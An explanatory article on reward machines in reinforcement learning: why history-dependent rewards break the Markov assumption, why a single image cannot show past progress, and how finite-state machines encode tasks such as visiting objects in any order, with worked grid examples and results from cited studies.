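# Reward machines for tasks that depend on history, and why the current image cannot show what has been done

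## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most methods assume that the reward for a step depends on that step alone. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that determines when the agent receives reward. It keeps a compact record of what the agent has already done in the current episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and the reward can depend on that record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their example tasks include patrolling four locations in a fixed order and delivering both coffee and mail to an office.

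### The Markov decision process

In this example, an 8 × 8 grid has a red object at (2, 2), a green one at (7, 2) and a blue one at (7, 7). The coordinates give the column and row, counting from the bottom left corner. The agent starts at (3, 2), one cell to the right of red, and moves one cell at a time. This is a simplified version of GeoGrid, a test environment that *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The original has six objects, a circle and a triangle in each colour.

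The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations the environment can be in | The 64 cells the agent can stand on |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Up, down, left, right |
| Transition probabilities, p(s′ given s, a) | The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ | 1 for the neighbouring cell in that direction; at a wall the agent stays put |
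| Reward, r(s, a, s′) | A number for each transition | For example, 1 for stepping onto red, otherwise 0 |
| Discount factor, γ | How much each step of delay shrinks a reward | 0.9 |

A model is called "Markov" when the probability of reaching the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got to the present state.

A policy, π(a given s), assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, a policy might include the rule "always go left on (3, 2)". The return is the sum of future rewards, discounted for delay: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the next action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the tenth action from now adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. The environment or the policy can be random, so the agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

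The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose for now that the whole task is to reach the red object, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Under the best policy, going left from (3, 2) has a Q-value of 1. Going right has a Q-value of 0.81, because the agent must then move back two cells and only gets the reward on its third action.

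The Q-values of a best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ given s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. Many learning algorithms adjust their estimates until this equation holds. In the grid, a table of 64 × 4 = 256 numbers is enough to hold these estimates. The equation contains no term for how the agent reached s, which is harmless only if neither the transitions nor the reward depends on that history.

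### States and observations

The state contains everything about the environment that affects what happens next. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, and it may leave out part of the state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can move from a corridor into a cyan room only if it has already visited another room, which contains a key. The agent observes "corridor" whether or not the move will succeed, so the state must also include whether it has visited the room with the key. A camera image is also only a partial observation, a limitation that *Rewarding DINO* (2026) acknowledges for its own image-based reward model.

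In the corridor, history matters because the observation omits something about how the environment works. History can also matter when the agent sees the environment perfectly. If the agent in the grid knows exactly which cell it is on and where the objects are, any remaining difficulty comes from the reward.

### One step, two correct rewards

The task is to visit all three objects in any order. The reward should be 1 on the step that reaches the last unvisited object and 0 on every other step.

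Two routes to the blue object can end with the same step, up from (7, 6) to (7, 7), but require different rewards for it. On the first route, the agent takes 11 moves, going left to red, right five cells to green, and up five cells to blue. On the second, it takes nine moves, going right three cells, stopping just short of green, then up four, right one, and up one. The correct reward for the last step is 1 on the first route, because the step completes the task, and 0 on the second, because the agent hasn't visited red or green.

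A function r(s, a, s′) has one value for this transition, so any value the designer picks is wrong for one of the routes. The problem gets worse if the episode continues after the task is complete, because the agent can step down from blue and up again. This repeats the transition that just earned the reward, but the correct value is now 0.

The designer might approximate the task with a reward of 1 for every arrival on any object. The best policy for that reward is bad at the task. From (3, 2), an agent that steps onto red and off again forever has a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, about 5.26. The tour of all three objects gives 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰, about 1.94. If the agent finishes the tour and then steps on and off blue forever, its return is about 3.43. So the agent does best by never visiting green or blue.

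The agent's policy also needs a memory to complete this task in the fewest moves. The 11-move tour is the shortest from (3, 2), and it passes through (3, 2) twice, leaving to the left at the start and to the right after the agent has visited red. A policy that fixes one move for each cell cannot do both. It can still complete the task by leaving red along the bottom row, but that takes 13 moves. In other layouts, the lack of memory could add more moves or none.

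### Non-Markovian reward

The history at time t is the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t of states and actions so far. A Markovian reward depends only on the latest transition, while a non-Markovian reward can depend on the whole history, so two histories that end in the same transition can have different rewards. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, defines a non-Markovian reward as a function from finite sequences of state-action pairs to real numbers. Markovian rewards are the special case in which nothing before the last transition affects the reward.

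The standard example in the literature has the same structure as the grid. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an office laid out as a 12 × 9 grid, where the agent must go to the coffee machine and then to the office. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it steps left from (4, 6) to the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice to the office. If it goes straight down from (4, 6) instead, its last step is the same but the reward is 0.

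If a designer ignores the reward's dependence on history and runs an ordinary algorithm, the algorithm finds a compromise across histories that it cannot tell apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) considers a robot that should make coffee when someone has asked for it. If the robot's state does not record the request, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how costly the coffee is to make.

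That paper's remedy is to add the missing information to the state, such as a variable for "someone has ordered coffee and not yet received it". Except in pathological cases, some addition of this kind makes the reward Markovian again. The hard part is choosing a small one. Storing the complete history would work in principle, but from a single starting cell there are already 4¹¹ sequences of eleven moves, about 4.2 million. For this task, the added variable only needs to record which of the three objects the agent has visited, so it has eight possible values. Pairing each cell with each value gives at most 64 × 8 = 512 states, and over those states the reward depends only on the latest transition.

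### Propositions

To specify which parts of the history matter, a designer needs a set of propositions, which are named facts or events that are true or false at each step. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) lists five for GeoGrid: the agent stands on a red object, a green object, a blue object, a circle, or a triangle. Several can be true together, as when the agent stands on the red circle. The three-object grid needs only the colours.

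A labelling function gives the set of propositions that hold at each step. In the 2018 paper, its input is a state. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues extended its input to the whole transition, so propositions can also describe momentary events such as "the agent has just picked up a box".

The labelling function turns a history into a sequence of labels. The 11-move route through the grid becomes red, four empty labels, green, four empty labels, and blue. The nine-move route becomes eight empty labels and then blue. The final step is the same in both routes, but the label sequences differ, as do the correct rewards.

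The translation is meant to discard a great deal, including every cell without an object on it, but it can discard too much. Parac and colleagues state that the labels must preserve enough information to determine the reward and the end of the episode. If the task also required the agent to avoid triangles, the three colour propositions would not be enough. Remembering past labels would not help, because no label would record whether an object was a triangle.

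### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is always in exactly one of a fixed, finite number of states. Each input moves it to a next state, possibly the same one, which depends only on the current state and the input.

A subway turnstile is a simple case. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. It starts locked, and a coin unlocks it. Pushing the unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again. Pushing the locked turnstile has no effect, and neither does putting another coin in the unlocked one.

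The same push therefore has two results, depending on whether a coin has gone in since the last person passed. The turnstile stores only that one bit, not a list of coins and pushes, because its behaviour depends on nothing else in the past. So three coins in a row leave it in the same state as one, and a customer who overpays still gets through only once.

Some finite-state machines only accept or reject a sequence of inputs. Others, called transducers, produce an output at every step. A reward machine is a transducer whose inputs are labels and whose outputs are rewards.

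### Where the idea came from

The idea arose in the 1990s, about two decades before the name, in decision-theoretic planning, where a program computes a policy from a known model of the environment instead of learning one by trial. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, argued that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They observed that it is often difficult for a designer to enlarge the state space by hand until it holds enough history. In their approach, the designer instead assigns values to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times. An algorithm then constructs an equivalent Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

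Their follow-up, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), shows how the logic works. The logic has operators such as "once" (true at some point up to now) and "previously" (true at the step before). One of the paper's examples is a reward for achieving a goal within k steps of a request. The logic can also express the grid task. If D stands for "once red, and once green, and once blue", then "D, and not previously D" is true only at the step that reaches the last object, because D becomes true there and stays true afterward.

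The two papers differ in how they store the history. The 1996 algorithm lists every state of the new process explicitly. It can find the smallest process that works, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the problem. The 1997 method adds variables such as "once red" to a compact description and never lists the states. It may store more history than necessary, and it relies on the solver to ignore what does not matter. Suppose, for example, that the reward is for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes any delivery too risky, the solver can ignore how long ago the order came in.

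In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues brought a related approach to reinforcement learning, where the agent does not know the transition probabilities. They saw less reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since somebody has to program that function and an agent with access to its structure can use it to break the problem into parts and learn faster. Several earlier methods derived an automaton from a logical formula. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the 2018 paper instead studied the machine itself, separately from the question of where it came from. A designer could now write a machine directly, without starting from a formula.

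## Why can an image of the present not show what has already been done?

Many agents observe through a camera. In the three-object grid, an image shows the agent's cell and all three objects, but visiting an object does not change how it looks. The 11-move route and the nine-move route to blue end in the same image, although only the 11-move route completes the task. An agent that acts on the latest image alone cannot know which objects it still has to visit.

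### Two histories, one image

Suppose that two histories, A and B, end in the same image, but the agent should go left after A and right after B. A policy that uses only the latest image has the same action probabilities after both histories. If it goes left with probability q, it is correct with probability q after A and at most 1 − q after B. When A and B are equally common, it is therefore correct at most half the time. A larger network or longer training cannot raise that limit, because the image does not show which history occurred.

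A program that computes rewards from the latest image has the same problem, because it cannot tell the two routes to blue apart.

The argument dates back to at least 1996, when the survey *Reinforcement Learning* described an agent that leaves an office to find a printer and ends up in one of two places. Both look like "hall", but they require different actions. The survey lists "perceptual aliasing" among the names for this problem.

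In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a successful agent must have inside it, and measures regret, the fraction of the best achievable success rate that an agent misses. Suppose the correct action succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. A policy that treats histories A and B alike then succeeds 50% of the time on average, however it randomises, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with low average regret on such choices must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. This applies only to differences that the tasks test. If the same action is best after both histories, the agent loses nothing by confusing them.

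### A three-cell corridor

A corridor of three cells makes it easy to calculate how much worse an agent does without memory. The agent starts in the middle and has to visit both ends. Each image shows only which cell the agent is in.

An agent with memory can finish the task in three steps by going to one end, back to the middle, and on to the other end. An agent that follows a fixed rule from images to actions never finishes, because the rule has only one action for the middle cell. If that action is "left", the agent moves between the middle and the left end forever.

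A randomised rule does better. Let it go left from the middle with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, and always step back from an end. The first step reaches one of the ends. With probability p this is the left end, and the agent still needs the right one. Each attempt takes two steps, one back to the middle and one out again, and succeeds with probability 1 − p. On average the agent needs 1/(1 − p) attempts, or 2/(1 − p) steps. The calculation for starting with the right end is the same with p and 1 − p swapped, so the expected total is

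1 + 2p/(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)/p

If x stands for p/(1 − p), the average is 1 + 2(x + 1/x) steps. This is smallest when x = 1, which means p = 1/2, and the average is then 5 steps. A rule that prefers one side takes longer, averaging about 19 steps when p = 0.9. The time varies a lot even with p = 1/2. Half of all runs finish in three steps, as fast as an agent with memory, but one in 32 is still going after 11 steps.

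In other problems, an agent that cannot see the full state loses much more than two extra steps. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), constructed an example with two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, a different action is correct. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it where it is. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can see the state can get a return of 10. Always taking the same action gives at best a reward of 1 once and then −1 at every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing at random gives an average return of 0. Alternating between the two actions gives at least 8, but requires the agent to remember its last action. These gaps grow in proportion to R, so the loss has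 no upper limit.

Singh and colleagues also showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q-values, settles on values that depend on how the agent explored during training. This is because the algorithm averages over the states that produce the same image, and the agent's behaviour determines how often each state occurs.

### Hidden state or history-dependent reward?

A better sensor can reveal a hidden part of the present state, such as whether the agent is carrying a key. It cannot help in the three-object grid, where the image already shows the entire state and the missing information is about the past.

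Hidden state and history-dependent reward pose the same form of problem for an agent choosing its next action. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied agents that earn reward from a reward machine but cannot see its state. They proved that this is equivalent to an ordinary partially observable problem whose hidden state combines the environment state and the machine state. So any method for handling hidden state can also be applied to history-dependent reward.

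Both problems can occur together. In one test environment, an agent drives along a road with a traffic light and has only a forward-facing camera. If it reverses through the junction, it does not see the colour of the light. The camera image therefore does not show whether the agent is running a red light or, afterwards, whether it has run one. The penalty arrives later.

A reward machine tracks only the history that affects the reward, so an agent may need a lot of memory that the machine doesn't provide. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a grid called MysteryPath, in which an invisible path leads to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which cells were safe. But the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A reward machine with a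 single state (apart from the final one) can issue that reward, and it keeps no record of the safe cells.

### When the past leaves a visible trace

Sometimes an image does show what the agent has done. Parac and Ardon used a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. A drawer stays open after the robot opens it, so if the task is to open both the drawer and the window, one image shows what remains to be done. The cube is always either on the floor or in the drawer, so even an image without the cube in view shows that it is in the drawer.

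The current image cannot show that a step was done if later events have erased its visible trace. If the task is to open a drawer and then close it, the final image can look just like the first.

A permanent change may also be out of view. In another of their environments, the agent walks around a room in first-person view and picks up coloured boxes and balls, which then vanish. If an image shows no red box, the agent may have picked it up or may be facing the other way. The vision-language model that labels these episodes is explicitly instructed not to confuse the two.

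A camera on the ceiling would show which objects were gone, but not the order in which they were removed. If the task is to pick up the red box before the green one, the room looks the same afterward whichever box was picked up first.

Similar ambiguities arise on physical robots. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports tests on three tasks, including a shell game, in which several stages of an episode can produce similar images. A policy with memory of the episode succeeded in 78% of trials on average across five evaluation settings. Without memory, performance dropped sharply whenever the image did not show the robot's progress. *Chronos* (2026) notes that a scene can look almost identical before and after an important event, even though the correct next action has changed.

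### Stacking recent frames

The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which gives the policy the last few images instead of one. Four frames are enough to capture how objects move in Atari games, according to *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025).

An agent that sees the previous image as well as the current one can solve the three-cell corridor. When it is in the middle, the previous image shows which end it has just left, so it should go to the other one. On the first step there is no previous image, and the agent can go either way. The direction of travel acts as a memory, and this also works in a longer corridor as long as the agent never turns round partway.

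Computing the reward requires a third frame. In two frames, a step from the middle to the right end looks the same whether it is the agent's first move or the one that completes the task. The third frame shows whether the agent came from the left end.

Some tasks cannot be solved reliably with a window of recent images, whatever its fixed length. Suppose a robot makes one attempt to pick up a parcel, which works half the time. A lamp flashes for a single frame if the attempt succeeds, and afterwards the robot looks the same with or without the parcel. It then goes down a corridor of ten identical-looking cells to a junction, where it must turn left if it has the parcel and right if it does not. A window of four images no longer includes the flash when the robot reaches the junction. The four images are the same in both cases, so the robot turns the correct way half the time. A window of 12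 images would include the flash, but it would fail in a corridor of 11 cells. One bit of memory that records whether the lamp flashed is enough for a corridor of any length.

The example is designed to stop the robot from storing the bit in its own movements. If the robot could keep retrying the pickup, it could wait for the flash before leaving, so being in the corridor would imply success. If it could see its position, it could zigzag after a failure and go straight after a success, and a short window would be enough to tell whether the pickup had succeeded.

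The T-maze is a standard test with the same structure. A cue at the start shows the agent which way to turn at the end of a corridor. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that an agent that controls its own pace might stay in the corridor for any length of time, so no finite window of recent images is guaranteed to include the cue. They propose an agent that learns which stored image to discard when a new one arrives. It then needs to store only two images, the cue and the current view, however long the maze is.

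The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with their length, and Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) showed in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* that the difficulty of learning an arbitrary function of the window does too. The grid has 64 possible images, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four, although most of them contain impossible jumps.

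Eberhard and colleagues suggest replacing the window with a running average of all past observations, z_t = λz_{t−1} + (1 − λ)y_t, where y_t is the latest observation and λ controls how slowly old observations fade. Under mild conditions the average still contains the complete history, but old events become hard to read from it. If two histories share their last 20 observations, their averages differ by at most 0.17 when λ = 0.9 and by about a millionth when λ = 0.5. In the T-maze, the method needs much less data than a window does if λ is large enough.

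In robotics, even a long window of frames may cover little time. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving State Ambiguity in Robot Manipulation via Adaptive Working Memory Recoding*, built a policy that uses the last 300 frames, or about ten seconds. They warn that simply extending the window takes more computation and can cause severe overfitting. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that longer histories often make a robot worse at tasks that need no memory. Its own policy, which recalls history selectively, improved performance by 30.1% on tasks that need memory and remained competitive on the others.

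A policy may also fail to use information that is in its window. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compared agents that received one observation with agents that received the last 32, which were enough to estimate the hidden state. In the agents with 32 observations, the part that estimates future reward still behaved as if it had no memory.

### Recurrent networks

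A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. It has no fixed window, so it could in principle store the parcel bit indefinitely, but it has to learn through training what to store.

Li and colleagues tested this with recurrent PPO, a widely used algorithm for partially observable problems, in three environments with image or sensor input. The agents received rewards from a reward machine but no information about its state, and made little progress in any environment. Agents that also received a trained model's prediction of the machine state did almost as well as agents given the true labels.

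Storing past information does not seem to be the main difficulty. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Jin (2026) kept the recurrent part of the network fixed and trained only the part that reads from it. These networks could still recall information over hundreds of steps, with less than half the usual number of trainable parameters. *RMBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark unrelated to reward machines, evaluated eight policies on nine simulated tasks that require memory. The main bottleneck was detecting when a subtask had ended, not how the policy represented its memory.

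In August 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues published a controlled study of when recurrent memory works. They trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, each with and without an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. They used two bonuses, called E3B and NovelD, and ran every combination with ten random seeds. There were three environments:

- In MysteryPath, the agent has to find the invisible path by trial and error and remember it.
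- In MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start and later has to choose the matching one at a junction. It can see only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to go and look for the first object. Guessing at the junction succeeds half the time.
- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat them in reverse order. There is nothing to explore.

The table gives average success rates near the end of training, when reward arrives only at the end of an episode.

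| Network | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B | TinyReproduce, no bonus | TinyReproduce, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
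| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The network without memory never exceeds 0.50 in MemoryS13, as expected from the same-image argument. Three of the networks with memory do no better until they get a bonus. They can clearly store the one bit they need, but without the bonus they do not learn to go and look at the first object. MysteryPath requires remembering much more, and there the bonus mainly helps RetNet and GatedDeltaNet. In TinyReproduce the bonus makes almost no difference. NovelD produced broadly similar results.

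The researchers then changed the rewards in MysteryPath. An extra 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised RetNet to 0.75 and GatedDeltaNet to 0.67 without any bonus. Small rewards for re-entering familiar cells lowered all five networks with memory to between 0.02 and 0.07. Frequent rewards helped only when they were for the behaviour the agent had to remember.

A small penalty for each step off the path was worse still. It did not change the best policy, since a perfect agent never leaves the path, but without a bonus every network ended up with a success rate of 0. The agents learned which cells were safe and stayed on them until time ran out. Either bonus brought the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 0.55 and 0.59. The study used one learning algorithm and only environments with discrete actions, so the numbers may not carry over to robots.

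### Full sequences and painted objects

Another option is to show a vision-language model the entire episode. Parac and Ardon included a baseline in which the model receives the frames in order and identifies the first one where the whole task is complete. The frames contain the necessary history, but agents trained on these judgements did worse on every task than agents with a reward machine. The two kinds of agent also had different policies and rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to how the model interpreted the frames.

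A model that rates progress from frames shown in order may score a frame higher just because it comes later. Generative Value Learning avoids this by shuffling the frames before prompting the model for the percentage of the task completed in each. But the model must then rate each image without information about what came before it.

In November 2026, Parac and Ardon measured how much this matters in the GeoGrid task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle". They collected 200 episodes in which the agent took an optimal route, and had the model estimate progress from shuffled frames. They calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames, where 1 means the estimates put the frames in perfect order.

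| Condition | Rank correlation (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Plain images | 0.541 ± 0.028 |
| Visited objects painted yellow | 0.878 ± 0.006 |
| Episode split where the agent reaches the triangle | 0.986 ± 0.002 |

Plain images still contain some clues. For example, a frame with the agent on a circle is probably from late in the episode. But if the agent is between a triangle and a circle, the frame does not show whether the agent is still on its way to the triangle. Yellow paint removes most of that ambiguity.

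To make the split, the vision-language model first identified the frame where the agent reached the triangle, then estimated progress separately in each part. This makes the problem easier because the model considers only one goal at a time and the split already determines which frames belong to the later part. The 0.986 therefore does not measure memory alone. The test also covers only one two-stage task on a very simple grid, and it evaluates estimates of progress, not the behaviour of a trained agent.

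Painting visited objects is a form of external memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* studied a more general version that adds a set of memory bits to the agent's observation. With enough bits, a policy that uses only the current observation and the bits can be optimal, but learning to use them is difficult. *The act of remembering* (2020) shows that adding such a memory does not generally turn the problem into a Markov decision process, so algorithms that rely on the Markov assumption lose their usual guarantees.

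The paint in GeoGrid avoids this difficulty because the environment applies it by a fixed rule, but the rule has to suit the task. If the agent must visit three objects in any order, marking the visited ones is enough. If the order matters, identical marks are not enough, because visiting red then green leaves the same image as visiting green then red. If the agent has to repeat the tour, something must remove the paint after each round. Yellow paint also covers an object's original colour, which was harmless here only because the task was about shapes. Parac and Ardon note that the modified environment is not available at test time. A reward machine also updates its memory by a fixed rule, but it stores the result in the machine state, so the image does not have to change.

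## What is a reward machine, and how does it say "in any order"?

To write a reward machine, a designer lists the possible machine states and specifies what each event does in each of them.

### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set of propositions, P. A label is the set of propositions that are true at one step, so three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible labels, including the empty one. The machine has five parts.

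| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| U | Machine states | A finite set of states in which the task is still in progress |
| u₀ | Initial state | The state in U where every episode starts |
| F | Terminal states | States that end the task; F can be empty |
| δᵤ | Transition function | Takes a state in U and a label, and gives the next state, in U or F |
| δᵣ | Reward function | Determines the reward |

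After each action, the labelling function L turns the latest transition into a label, L(s, a, s′). If the machine is in state u, its next state is δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In a simple reward machine, the reward is the number δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

In the general form, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function, and the agent's reward is that function's value for (s, a, s′). The reward can therefore depend on details that no proposition captures. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot runs back and forth between two points. It gets a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step, which grows with the square of the forces on its joints. A finite set of yes-or-no propositions cannot represent those forces exactly, so a simple machine cannot compute the penalty, but a general machine can include it in each state's reward function.

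Every simple machine can be rewritten in the general form by building the labelling function into the reward functions. The examples below are all simple machines.

### Coffee without broken decorations

In the office grid, one task is to deliver coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration, which would break it. The machine has two states for when the task is in progress and two ways to end.

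| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Decoration | Failed | 0 |
| No coffee | Coffee, no decoration | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office, no decoration | Delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

Suppose an agent walks through the office on its way to the coffee machine, and its six steps have the labels empty, office, empty, coffee, empty, office. The first "office" has no effect, because the reward machine is still in "No coffee". The fourth label moves it to "Has coffee", and the sixth ends the episode with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

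In a failed episode, the labels might be empty, coffee, empty, decoration. The second label moves the machine to "Has coffee" and the fourth moves it to "Failed". The episode ends with a return of 0, even if the agent was one step from the office.

### One state for each set of visited objects

For the three-object grid, the machine has one state for each set of visited objects. The table gives the next state for each label.

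| Visited so far | Label: red | Label: green | Label: blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red | Green | Blue |
| Red | No change | Red, green | Red, blue |
| Green | Red, green | No change | Green, blue |
| Blue | Red, blue | Green, blue | No change |
| Red, green | No change | No change | Done, reward 1 |
| Red, blue | No change | Done, reward 1 | No change |
| Green, blue | Done, reward 1 | No change | No change |

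The machine has eight states, counting "Done", and 12 transitions that change the state. All rewards are 0 except on the three transitions to "Done". The empty label leaves the state unchanged.

The 11-move route through the grid takes the machine from "None" through "Red" and "Red, green" to "Done". The nine-move route takes it only from "None" to "Blue", which gives no reward.

A reward machine can express "in any order" because different orders lead to the same state. Red then green and green then red both lead to "Red, green", and the remaining task is the same. A machine for one fixed order, such as red, green, blue, needs only four states and three transitions.

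With n objects, the any-order machine has 2ⁿ states, since each object is either visited or not. Each object is unvisited in half the states, so it accounts for 2ⁿ⁻¹ transitions, for a total of n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The fixed-order machine has n + 1 states and n transitions.

| Objects | Any order: states | Any order: transitions | Fixed order: states | Fixed order: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
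| 6 | 64 | 192 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 11 | 10 |

Ten objects can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, so 1,024 states is already a large saving over a separate record for each order.

It is also the minimum. Suppose a machine were in the same state after two different incomplete sets of visits. Some object, say green, is in only one of the sets. If the agent now visits every object except green, it completes the task in one case but not in the other. The machine would give the same rewards in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

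This argument assumes that the labels indicate only where the agent is. If objects vanished when the agent reached them, and a proposition was true when none were left, two states would be enough for any number of objects, because the environment itself would contain the record of which had been reached.

### Partly ordered tasks

A task may restrict the order of events without fixing it completely. The machine then needs states only for the sets of events that can have happened without breaking those restrictions.

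In one GeoGrid task from Li and colleagues, the agent must visit both red objects before any blue one, and both blue objects before any green one. The order within a colour is free. While the agent is working on the red objects, the machine has to distinguish four situations: neither visited, only the circle, only the triangle, or both. The blue pair and the green pair each add three more, for a total of 10.

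In a less restrictive task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent in a box of moving balls must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, but it can switch between the three sequences at any time. Each sequence has three stages (not started, half done and finished), so the machine needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

| Order of six events | States |
|---|---|
| Any order | 64 |
| Three ordered pairs, freely interleaved | 27 |
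| Both reds, then both blues, then both greens | 10 |
| One fixed order | 7 |

The designer must also decide what happens if the agent visits an object too early. The machine can ignore the visit, so the agent has to come back later, or it can end the episode. Li and colleagues chose to end it. Their machine has 10 states and 18 transitions, which is consistent with 12 transitions for progress and six for mistakes. Successful and failed episodes end in the same terminal state, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

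### Repeated and simultaneous events

If the agent returns to an object it has already visited, the machine stays in the same state and gives no reward, so the agent can no longer collect rewards by repeatedly stepping on and off red.

If the agent starts an episode on an object, Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine does not count that object until the agent arrives on it again, because the machine receives its first label after the first action. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) includes the label of the starting state, so the object counts at once.

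Two propositions can also become true at the same step. The transition function takes the whole label, so by definition there is exactly one next state. In practice, however, designers usually draw a machine as a graph with a logical condition on each edge, and one label can satisfy the conditions on two edges leaving the same state.

For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues drew a machine in 2018 for delivering coffee and mail, collected in either order. One edge from the initial state has the condition "coffee" and another has "mail". A label containing both would satisfy both edges, and the drawing does not specify which to follow. This never happens in the office, because the coffee and the mail are in different places.

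Furelos-Blanco and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by making the conditions mutually exclusive, such as "coffee and not mail" on one edge and "mail" on the other. If both events occur together, the machine records only the mail, and the agent has to get the coffee again. To give credit for both, the designer needs a third edge, "coffee and mail", that leads to the state where the agent has both. If any combination of the three coloured objects could be reached at once, the any-order machine would need 19 transitions instead of 12.

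Logical conditions still make a machine much shorter to write. With six ball colours, there are 64 possible labels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that a machine for the task "red then green" can need 64 edges if it lists labels individually, but only two if it uses conditions.

### Loops and safety constraints

A loop is a transition back to an earlier state. In the office grid, one machine rewards the agent for patrolling locations A, B, C and D in that order. It has four states and no terminal state. Reaching A, B and C in turn moves the machine forward one state each time. Reaching D then gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to its initial state, so the agent can start another round.

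To make the three-object tour repeat, the designer can redirect the three transitions that led to "Done" back to "None", keeping their reward of 1. This leaves seven states. An agent that finishes on blue can then step off and back on to get credit for blue again before going to green and red, so the next tour takes 12 moves. If the designer wants the last object of one tour to count as the first of the next, finishing on blue should lead to the state "Blue" instead. The next tour then takes 10 moves.

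A safety constraint adds an edge from every state where the task is still in progress to a terminal state. In another GeoGrid task, the agent must visit the three colours in a fixed order while avoiding triangles. Stepping on a triangle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and every other edge has the extra condition "and not triangle". The same constraint would add seven edges and at most one state to the any-order machine, whereas one more object to visit would double the number of states.

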